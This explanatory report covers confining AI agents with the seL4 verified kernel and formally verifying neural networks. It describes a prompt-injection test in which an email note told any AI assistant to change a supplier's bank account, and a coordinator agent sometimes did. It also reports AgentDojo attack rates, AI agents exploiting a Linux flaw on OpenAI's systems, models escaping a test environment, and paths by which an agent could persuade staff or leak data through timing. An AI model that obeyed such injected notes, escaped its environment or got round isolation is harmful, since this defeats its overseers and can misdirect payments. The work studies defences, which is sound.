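In the system described in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026), scout agents pick out the parts of the kernel most worth examining, and analyst agents look for suspicious logic there. Other agents then try to reproduce each suspected flaw in a virtual machine, turn it into a working exploit and draft a patch for a person to review.

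The agents examined 2,308 suspected flaws, reproduced 1,724 and built 1,169 working exploits, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026). Some exploits relied on the same flaw, which left 948 distinct ones. The virtual machines ran a standard version of Linux with its security protections on. OpenAI had done a similar run three months earlier:

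| | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol | An unreleased model for cybersecurity |
| Distinct flaws exploited | 166 | 948 |
| Total cost | $513,690 | $1.21 million |
| Cost per flaw | About $3,100 | $1,279 |

Repairs took longer. By the end of the ten days of running and analysis, 61 of the flaws had fixes in the kernel and patches for another 43 were in preparation.

Most recorded Linux vulnerabilities are minor or affect obsolete drivers, as TechSpot points out, but each of these 948 came with a working exploit. A good sandbox would still block some of these exploits by reducing the number of kernel functions an agent can call. NVIDIA's *Which AI agent sandbox enforces kernel-level isolation instead of just container-level?* (2026) recommends the company's own OpenShell. OpenShell's limits still hold if an agent escapes from its container, the usual package that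 separates one program from the rest of a Linux system. But OpenShell enforces those limits with two Linux kernel features, so they fail if an attacker takes over the kernel. AI agents had already used a Linux flaw to gain extra privileges on OpenAI's own machines in July 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company’s Own Systems*.

A microkernel has fewer flaws because it is smaller, but small size doesn't guarantee security. In *seL4*, Heiser notes that three commercial systems built on microkernels, QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, have had critical vulnerabilities. A proof of functional correctness also rules out flaws that no search has found yet.

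### One agent in one partition

Suppose seL4 runs three partitions on one processor core, in turns of fixed length. Agent contains an AI agent, Records contains confidential customer data, and Checker reads the agent's answers and decides what to do with them.

```
Agent  ── shared page ──►  Checker          Records (no channel)
```

Agent has a capability to its own memory and another to a message channel. The channel is a page of shared memory that Agent can write to and Checker can only read. It replaces seL4's ordinary messages, which the confidentiality theorem doesn't allow between partitions.

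The program in Agent can either execute ordinary instructions or enter the kernel, for example by making a call. Integrity then follows in three steps:

1. Ordinary instructions can change only the processor's registers and the memory that Agent's page tables map, which is its own memory and the channel. The kernel replaces the registers when it switches partitions.
2. By the integrity theorem, a kernel call can change only what the policy lets Agent change. If the program tries to reach Records, it has no capability to use, so the kernel returns an error. The C code follows the specification, so no unusual combination of arguments can have a different effect.
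3. By authority confinement, Agent has no rights after the call that the policy didn't already give it. Steps 1 and 2 therefore apply to its next action too.

By induction, Agent can't change Records, no matter how many actions it takes. The argument doesn't depend on the program's code. The theorem covers every sequence of actions, including any that a more capable adversary might choose.

Suppose two runs differ only in a customer's balance in Records, which is 100 in one and 900 in the other. The confidentiality theorem implies that everything visible to Agent is the same in both runs, so its program takes the same actions and writes the same data to the channel. Agent therefore can't reveal the balance to Checker.

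An endless loop in Agent uses up only Agent's own turns, because the schedule is fixed. All of this assumes that the proofs cover the configuration and that the hardware behaves as the team modeled it.

### What the theorems leave open

The policy lets Agent send anything through its channel to Checker. A page holds 4,096 bytes, so at 100 turns a second Agent can send about 410,000 bytes of its choice every second. If Checker mishandles one of these messages, Agent may be able to take control of Checker and use its capabilities. seL4 doesn't prevent this, but it limits the damage to what Checker was allowed to do. A verified kernel also would not have fixed the flaw through which OpenAI models left a test environment in July 2026, a case cited in *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026). That flaw was in the proxy that served as the environment's only outlet.

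Most agents also need to receive tasks, which requires a channel from Checker to Agent. The confidentiality theorem then permits any data in Checker to reach Agent. If Records can also send data to Checker, a customer's balance could pass from Records through Checker to Agent, and ruling that out would require a separate proof about Checker.

The theorems do not cover people. Checker might display the agent's answer to an employee who has permission to change Records. If the answer persuades the employee to make a change, that change uses none of Agent's capabilities, and the policy graph does not include this path from Agent to Records.

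Agent might also learn something about Records from how long its own instructions take, since the confidentiality theorem doesn't cover timing channels and seL4's developers haven't finished their proof of time protection. Keeping Records on a separate computer keeps the two from sharing caches.

Most large language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which make guarantees harder. A GPU reads and writes the computer's memory directly, and seL4's proofs assume that no device does this. If the GPU can reach all of memory, one has to trust it and its large driver as much as the kernel. Many computers have a second memory-management unit that can restrict a device to certain pages of memory, but seL4's main proofs don't cover it. The GPU also has its own memory, which seL4 doesn't manage, so only the driver and the GPU can keep two users' data apart there.

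Red Hat offers a way to run models on graphics processors that keep the model and its data encrypted, so that even the computer's administrator can't read them. But this does not protect the rest of the computer from an agent.

### A team of agents on seL4

Alhindi's prototype appears to be the first system to run teams of language-model agents on seL4. Each agent and each tool is a separate program with its own memory, and an agent can call a tool only if it has a capability for that tool. The language model runs elsewhere, and a relay on an ordinary computer passes the agents' conversations to it. seL4 therefore limits what the model can do through these agents but does not control the computer that runs the model.

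One team of five agents pays a firm's invoices. The email agent reads mail from suppliers, and the invoice agent compares each invoice with the firm's records. One agent can approve payments and another can make them, so neither can pay anyone alone. The coordinator assigns the work and can change the bank's list of suppliers' accounts.

To find out whether this policy granted too much, Alhindi used a rule of thumb from Meta called the Rule of Two. An agent should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted text, seeing private data, and changing or sending something. All five agents follow the rule individually. But agents pass text to each other, so Alhindi wrote a program that traces where text can go, using the same system description from which seL4 sets up the capabilities. It marks every agent that untrusted text can reach and every agent that private data can reach, then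 reports any agent with both marks that can also act. It reported four of the five. One of the paths was:

```
supplier's email → email agent → invoice agent → coordinator → list of bank accounts
```

Alhindi tested this path with an email that contained a genuine invoice and a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's account number. In 40 runs, the note reached the coordinator 23 times, and the coordinator changed the account 7 times. Every step used a capability that the policy had granted, so the kernel allowed it. Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a simple program that contains no language model and passes on only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, no part of the note reached any agent.

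A second experiment used AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection, with 249 attacks and three runs of each. The agents used gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

| Functions the agent could call | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| All | 48% | 68% |
| Only those the task needs | 7% | 58% |

The 7% figure overstates the kernel's protection, since some attacks failed only because the model didn't carry them out. Alhindi also replaced the model with a script that made every call an attack needed. With the restricted functions, 67 of 248 attacks (27%) then succeeded, all using only functions that the task itself required. For example, an agent that has to pay a bill needs the function for sending money, and its capability for that function doesn't limit who receives it.

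Both rates would probably be higher in practice. Alhindi took the list of necessary functions from the benchmark's own solutions, while someone setting up a real agent rarely knows in advance what each task will need. The drop in completed tasks was not statistically significant, but 37 tasks are too few to rule out a real decline.

The prototype also falls outside seL4's proofs. It runs a debug build with the MCS scheduler on an emulated 64-bit Arm processor. Its agents call tools with ordinary seL4 messages, and the confidentiality theorem excludes such messages between partitions.

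### How much of the system needs a proof

Several groups want verified isolation for AI. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that control over capable AI should rest on proofs. In Alhindi's summary, their reason is that testing a limit against known attacks reveals little about the attacks a more capable model may find. In *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, the verification company Galois proposes using AI to write proofs about memory isolation and access control, including for critical AI infrastructure.

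Much of this work is still at the proposal stage. *Right to History* (2026) describes a system that trusts a small Rust core but none of the agents, and it leaves a machine-checked proof of the core to future work. InferNode's developers advertise proven isolation for agents because they checked billions of states, but that sounds more like exploring a model than proving something about the code. AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine is further along, since it already separates customers' virtual machines whatever software they run.

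A proof about seL4 covers very little of the software around a language model. Linux alone has about 40 million lines of source code by TechSpot's count, thousands of times as many as seL4. In *Provable Security*, Klein and colleagues expected security proofs to remain too hard for large mainstream operating systems. Language models have since made proofs much easier to produce, but at xv6's ratio of 240 lines of proof per line of code, a proof about all of Linux would need almost ten billion lines, as well as a specification of what Linux should do.

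The usual reply is that only the boundary needs a proof. *Towards proving security in the presence of large untrusted components* (Andronick, Greenaway and Elphinstone) proposes a framework for guaranteeing properties of a whole system without verifying its largest parts. In the example with three partitions, Agent could contain Linux and millions of lines of other software, and the argument would still hold because it covers any code. The engineers who rebuilt the Little Bird helicopter relied on this argument when they left the camera software in a Linux virtual machine.

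The reply is correct, but the boundary usually includes much more than the kernel. Alhindi's invoice system runs 22 separate programs on seL4, and only the five agents are untrusted. The other 17 are the five tools, a supervisor that can stop an agent, and eleven programs for devices and networking. They all have to work correctly, as do the relay and the program that generates the system description, and Alhindi has proved none of these correct. Most are small enough that the methods used for xv6 might be enough to verify them. Running the model on the same machine would add a graphics driver, which is far larger and controls hardware whose makers don't publish all the details a proof would need.

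## What can be proved about the behaviour of a trained neural network

A verified kernel can limit what an AI agent can access, but how the agent uses that access depends on a trained neural network. Researchers can prove some things about such networks, though much less than the seL4 team proved about its kernel.

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function, often relu, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. The code is short, and its specification is the formula it computes. A team could use the seL4 method to prove that some C code computes the formula correctly. But that theorem would hold for any weights, including random ones, so it would be no evidence that the network can recognise a pedestrian.

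Training automatically adjusts a network's weights until it does well on a large number of examples. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe the usual view of networks as programs that emerge from data, without anyone directing how they compute. The seL4 team could ask the kernel's programmers why a check was unnecessary, but nobody can explain a weight in that way. There is usually no specification either, because people use networks for tasks they can't define exactly, such as deciding which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian.

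### Local robustness

Researchers therefore prove narrower properties, most often local robustness. Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice could make an accurate network misclassify it. A network is locally robust at an input x if no change of at most e to each number in x alters the answer:

```
for every x′:   if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ e for every i,
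                then class(x′) = class(x)
```

Testing can't establish how a network behaves on every slightly altered version of an image, because there are too many versions to test. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 brightness values. If each value can go down by one step, stay the same or go up by one step, there are 3^3072 possible images, a number with more than 1,400 digits.

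Local robustness is also a weak property, since a network that classified every image as a cat would be perfectly robust. The theorem covers only the neighbourhood of one chosen image, so each new photograph needs its own proof. It also covers only the kind of change specified in the definition, which excludes most of the ways rain can alter a camera's images.

### Interval bounds

The simplest way to prove robustness is to calculate a range for every neuron instead of a single value. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

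```
y = relu(a + b) + relu(a − b) − 1
```

At a = 1 and b = 0, the output is 1. Suppose each input can change by up to 0.1. The ranges are then:

```
inputs       a from 0.9 to 1.1         b from −0.1 to 0.1
sums         a + b from 0.8 to 1.2     a − b from 0.8 to 1.2
after relu   the same, because both sums are positive
output       from 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6  to  1.2 + 1.2 − 1 = 1.4
```

If the network brakes a car whenever y is above 0, this proves it brakes for every input in the range. The method is sound, meaning the true output always lies within the calculated range, but that range is wider than necessary. Both sums are positive, so y = (a + b) + (a − b) − 1 = 2a − 1, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. An output of 0.6 would require b to be −0.1 in the first sum and 0.1 in the second. If the network brakes only when y is above 0.7, it still brakes every time, but the interval method can't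 prove it.

In a deep network these errors grow from layer to layer, and soon the ranges are too wide to prove anything. Better tools track how each neuron depends on the inputs, so b would cancel out here. A neuron whose sum z can be positive or negative is still difficult to bound, because relu bends at 0. If z lies between −1 and 1, a tool can use the line (z + 1)/2 as an upper bound for relu(z). When this bound is too loose, the tool splits the problem into z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0, since relu is linear in each case. But each split can double the number of cases, so 50 of these neurons could lead to 2^50 cases, about a million billion.

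### How far verifiers scale

Researchers compare their tools every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs and a property, and a tool has to prove the property or find a counterexample within a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools, while Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, had eight teams. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. These are some of its results:

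| Network | Weights | Input values | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence filter | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifiers for small images in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

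The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but in some of its problems only a single pixel changes. The vision transformers have under a thousandth as many weights, yet α,β-CROWN failed on more than a third of their problems. They use the same basic design as large language models, which have billions of weights. The designers of the transformer benchmark made the networks shallow and narrow to give tools a chance of verifying them, but they also removed the easiest problems.

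The aircraft networks are unusual in having a real specification. They advise pilots which way to turn, and ten properties describe what the advice should be in particular situations. Proving some of these properties took days in 2017, but α,β-CROWN now settles each of the 186 problems within two minutes.

The sentence filter is the closest the competition comes to a chatbot. Its networks detect, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers generate variations on a sentence, such as paraphrases and versions with typing errors, and draw the smallest box that contains the resulting points. A tool then has to prove that a small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. 61% of the boxes contained a counterexample, although a point in the box need not correspond to any sentence. A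 successful proof covers only the small network, not the language model that produced the numbers, and a paraphrase that nobody generated could fall outside the box.

Training a network to be easier to verify usually makes it less accurate. One classifier in the competition gets 84% of its test images right, and for 66% it is also provably robust when brightness values change by up to 2 steps out of 255. A network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8 steps gets less than 58% right and is provably robust for about 35%.

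### Trusting the verifier

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. A claimed proof is much harder to check, and VNN-COMP accepts one unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples many inputs and reports that a property holds if the sampled outputs give no sign of a violation. Its developer acknowledges that this method is unsound, but the organisers credited the tool with 204 proved properties. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of the transformer problems that the winner had struggled with. This may be a breakthrough, but the benchmark's designers had removed the problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose an unsound tool.

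NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, gave 94 answers that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, even though its two developers had Claude Code write it over two months. None of these tools checks its results with a small logical kernel, as Isabelle does. Ladner and colleagues describe a long-term goal of producing proofs that another program can check.

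Computer arithmetic is another source of error. Most verifiers treat weights and inputs as exact real numbers, but networks run on rounded ones. With 32-bit numbers, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) is 0, because −99,999,999 is rounded to −100,000,000. Two computers that add in a different order can therefore give different answers near a boundary between classes. The organisers checked every counterexample in one fixed version of the software, which makes the contest repeatable but doesn't extend the proofs to other machines. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) addresses the problem more directly with 912 pieces of C code, with known verdicts, for testing tools on networks as they actually run.

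### A network inside Isabelle

Isabelle can prove theorems about a neural network that are as trustworthy as its other theorems, but only if the network is tiny. In *Formalizing Neural Networks*, Brucker and Stell (2026) import trained networks into Isabelle/HOL from TensorFlow, a common machine-learning program. One of these networks classifies a four-pixel image, with each pixel between 0 (white) and 1 (black), as containing a line in one direction, a line in the other, or no line. It has 16 hidden neurons and made no mistakes on clean images of black lines.

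Isabelle proves that this network is equal to a short formula. If the pixels are p, q, r and t, with p next to q and r next to t, everything depends on one number:

```
n = p + 2q + 4r + 8t
```

The network has learned to treat the pixels as the digits of a binary number, n. When p and q are black and the others white, n is 3, and the network reports a line in the first direction if n is between 2.5 and 3.5. When r and t are black, n is 12, and the corresponding range is 11.5 to 12.5.

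Robustness can now be proved with simple arithmetic. If p and q are at least 0.96 and the other two pixels are at most 0.04, n is at least 0.96 × 3 = 2.88 and at most 3 + 0.04 × 12 = 3.48, so the network always gives the same answer. Brucker and Stell prove this in Isabelle. The claim would be false with a tolerance of 0.05, because n could reach 3.6. The formula also makes it easy to find images that the network misclassifies. If q is black, t is a pale grey of 0.1 and the rest are white, n is 2.8, and the network reports a line although only one pixel is dark.

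The theorem is about exact real numbers, and Brucker and Stell rely on test inputs to connect it with the network that TensorFlow runs.

This approach is hard to apply to larger networks. Daggitt (2026) points out in a talk that just writing down a network can crash a proof assistant, since even small networks have tens of millions of weights. PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, has more than 3,500 types of operation, and each would need a definition.

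Proof assistants do better with general theorems about networks. *Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function* (2025) presents an Isabelle/HOL proof that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to any desired accuracy. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

### Training against a verified constraint

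In *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (2025), Chevallier, Smola and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh used Isabelle on the training process instead. Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how badly the network is doing. The group turned rules about a sequence of events into a loss. The rules use temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually".

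Suppose a robot must always stay at least 0.1 from some point, and its distances at three successive moments are 0.15, 0.06 and 0.12. The loss for this rule is the largest shortfall, 0.04. The group proved in Isabelle/HOL that the loss is zero exactly when the path obeys the rule. (Training uses a smoothed version that approaches the exact loss.) They also proved the correctness of their formula for the derivative, which the training program uses to adjust the path. Isabelle then generated the code, so nobody had to translate the mathematics by hand.

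The theorem is about the loss, not the trained network. Training may stop before the loss reaches zero. Chevallier and colleagues report an example where this happened, though the path still became smoother. Even a loss of zero would guarantee nothing about paths that nobody had checked.

Their first experiment also shows how a path can satisfy a rule without achieving the rule's purpose. A path of 50 points had to avoid a disc of radius 0.1. Without a speed limit, training produced a path that jumped across the disc between one point and the next. The loss was zero because no point was inside the disc. The group added limits on speed and acceleration, which produced a wide arc around the disc. But the speed limit still allows steps of 0.15, and two points that far apart can both lie outside the disc while the line between them cuts 0.03 into it.

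### Compact proofs

In the four-pixel example, the proof was short because Isabelle had already derived what the network computes. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the algorithm that a network's weights implement.

Researchers trained small transformers to pick out the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64^4 possible inputs, about 17 million, so running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy. This is infeasible for a language model, because the number of possible 1,000-word texts with a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 4,700 digits.

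A shorter proof uses the network's algorithm. The transformer gives more attention to larger numbers, then copies the number that gets the most attention to its output. A proof that bounds how much more attention each number gets than smaller ones, and how reliably the model copies, doesn't have to check every combination of four numbers. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such proof strategies and tried them on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed a lower accuracy, but a better understanding of the model gave a better guarantee for the same length of proof.

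The main obstacle was noise. Besides the algorithm, the weights contain many small errors with no apparent pattern, and a proof must allow for the possibility that they all have the same sign. For example, 100 errors of 0.01 can add up to 1, though they typically add up to about 0.1 if their signs are random. The gap widens as the number of errors grows, since the worst case is proportional to that number and the typical case only to its square root.

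Later work has made some progress on equally small problems. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proof took about a third as long as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The saving is modest, but earlier explanations of these networks had given no useful guarantee.

In *Formal Verification, Heuristic Explanations and Surprise Accounting* (2024), Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center proposes giving up strict proof for large networks in favour of explanations that can treat errors as unrelated until someone finds a connection between them. This would avoid having to assume the worst-case sum of the errors, but such an explanation can be wrong, and an adversary may look for inputs on which the errors reinforce each other.

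### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro argue that people can use proofs to control powerful AI even if nobody can analyse the network. They want AI systems that provably meet human-specified requirements. They expected AI to find the proofs, as language models now do, and hoped to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is much easier to verify.

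*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), sets out a general framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The framework also allows weaker evidence, such as a proven upper limit on the probability of harm.

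Suppose a neural network controls an insulin pump. A very simple version of the framework would be:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| World model | One unit of insulin lowers blood sugar by 1.5 to 3 points, and the sensor is accurate to within 1 point |
| Safety specification | Blood sugar never falls below 4 |
| Verifier | Checks every dose before the pump delivers it |

If the sensor shows 9, the true value is at least 8. The network proposes two units, which could lower the value by 6 points, to 2, so the verifier rejects the dose. One unit would leave at least 5, so the verifier would allow it. The approach is attractive because the verifier never has to examine the network, and the guarantee would be the same if the network were malicious. seL4 similarly confines a program without analysing its code.

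Verifiers can also prove properties of a small controller in advance. One VNN-COMP benchmark concerns a simulated drone. Its designers trained a controller together with a function that assigns a number to every state of the drone. The number should fall at every step until the drone is stable. Such a function is hard to find but much easier to check. The two best tools settled all 80 problems, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. The benchmark uses another small neural network to approximate how a drone flies, so how well the proofs apply to a real drone depends on the accuracy of that approximation.

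### Modelling the world and people

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) criticises the reliance on a world model. Proofs start from complete sets of rules, and Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no such rules for the situations that matter. Even with perfect rules, a verifier would also need accurate data about the current state of the world. He concludes that people should be very sceptical of promises of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near future.

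In the insulin pump example, one unit might lower a patient's blood sugar by 5 points if they have just exercised. The verifier would still allow one unit at a reading of 9, and the true value could fall to 3. The proof would be valid, but the patient would be in danger. Doctors at least know roughly what to measure for a pump, whereas proving that an AI system will never design a dangerous virus would require predicting what an arbitrary piece of DNA does inside a human body.

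People are even harder to model. *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2022) lists modelling human behaviour among the open problems, and Seshia also co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI paper. A self-driving car shares the road with drivers whose behaviour no known equation describes. An assistant that gives advice affects the world almost entirely through what people decide to do with its advice.

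Supporters reply that a world model only has to include what will happen among the possibilities, not predict it. If the pump's designers allow for a fall of up to 5 points per unit, the verifier permits at most (8 − 4)/5 = 0.8 units at a reading of 9. The patient who has exercised is then safe, but treatment is slower for everyone else. If the designers allow for 20 points, the limit is 0.2 units, and the pump becomes nearly useless. A wide enough model is therefore easy to write for almost any system, but for many systems it would rule out every useful action.

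Another reply is to monitor the system while it runs. If blood sugar falls faster than the model allows, the pump can stop and sound an alarm. This works when the first departure from the model is small and the system has a safe state to return to. It would not help if a virus had already escaped or a person had already sent the money.

A verifier can also restrict the form of the output. A pump controller that can only send a number between 0 and 5 has little opportunity to manipulate anyone. But this doesn't help with a general assistant, because people use it to produce free-form text. Dickson's objection is strongest for such assistants, and nobody has proposed a usable specification of what they may say. It is much weaker for systems like pumps and power grids, whose engineers already rely on approximate models with safety margins.

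### ARIA's change of plan

The largest attempt to put this framework into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has £59 million. Dalrymple designed it and led it at first. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would build consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a verifier like the one for the insulin pump.

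Both halves of the plan have changed. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had cancelled a competition for a team to develop the necessary machine learning because it now expected most of these abilities to appear soon without its help. The new director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that the £18 million for this work had gone into tools for modelling and proof. She also now considers a timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, so the programme concentrates on making society more resilient.

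The tools still follow the framework and are meant to let large numbers of AI agents build world models, specifications and proofs together, for systems that mix software, physics and neural networks. A specification might limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. Ammann expects people to focus on auditing specifications and assumptions. The programme is also funding research on who should decide which risks are acceptable.

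The first applications are mostly in cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can produce proofs about software and hardware in real use, with goals that range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Ammann cites the HACMS helicopter project as a precedent, and ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, started HACMS at DARPA. The programme runs until the end of 2027. Its leaders attribute the new direction to the pace of AI and the state of international politics, not to Dickson's arguments, but those arguments are weakest in cybersecurity, because a processor's instruction set is a far more complete world model than anyone has for a human body.
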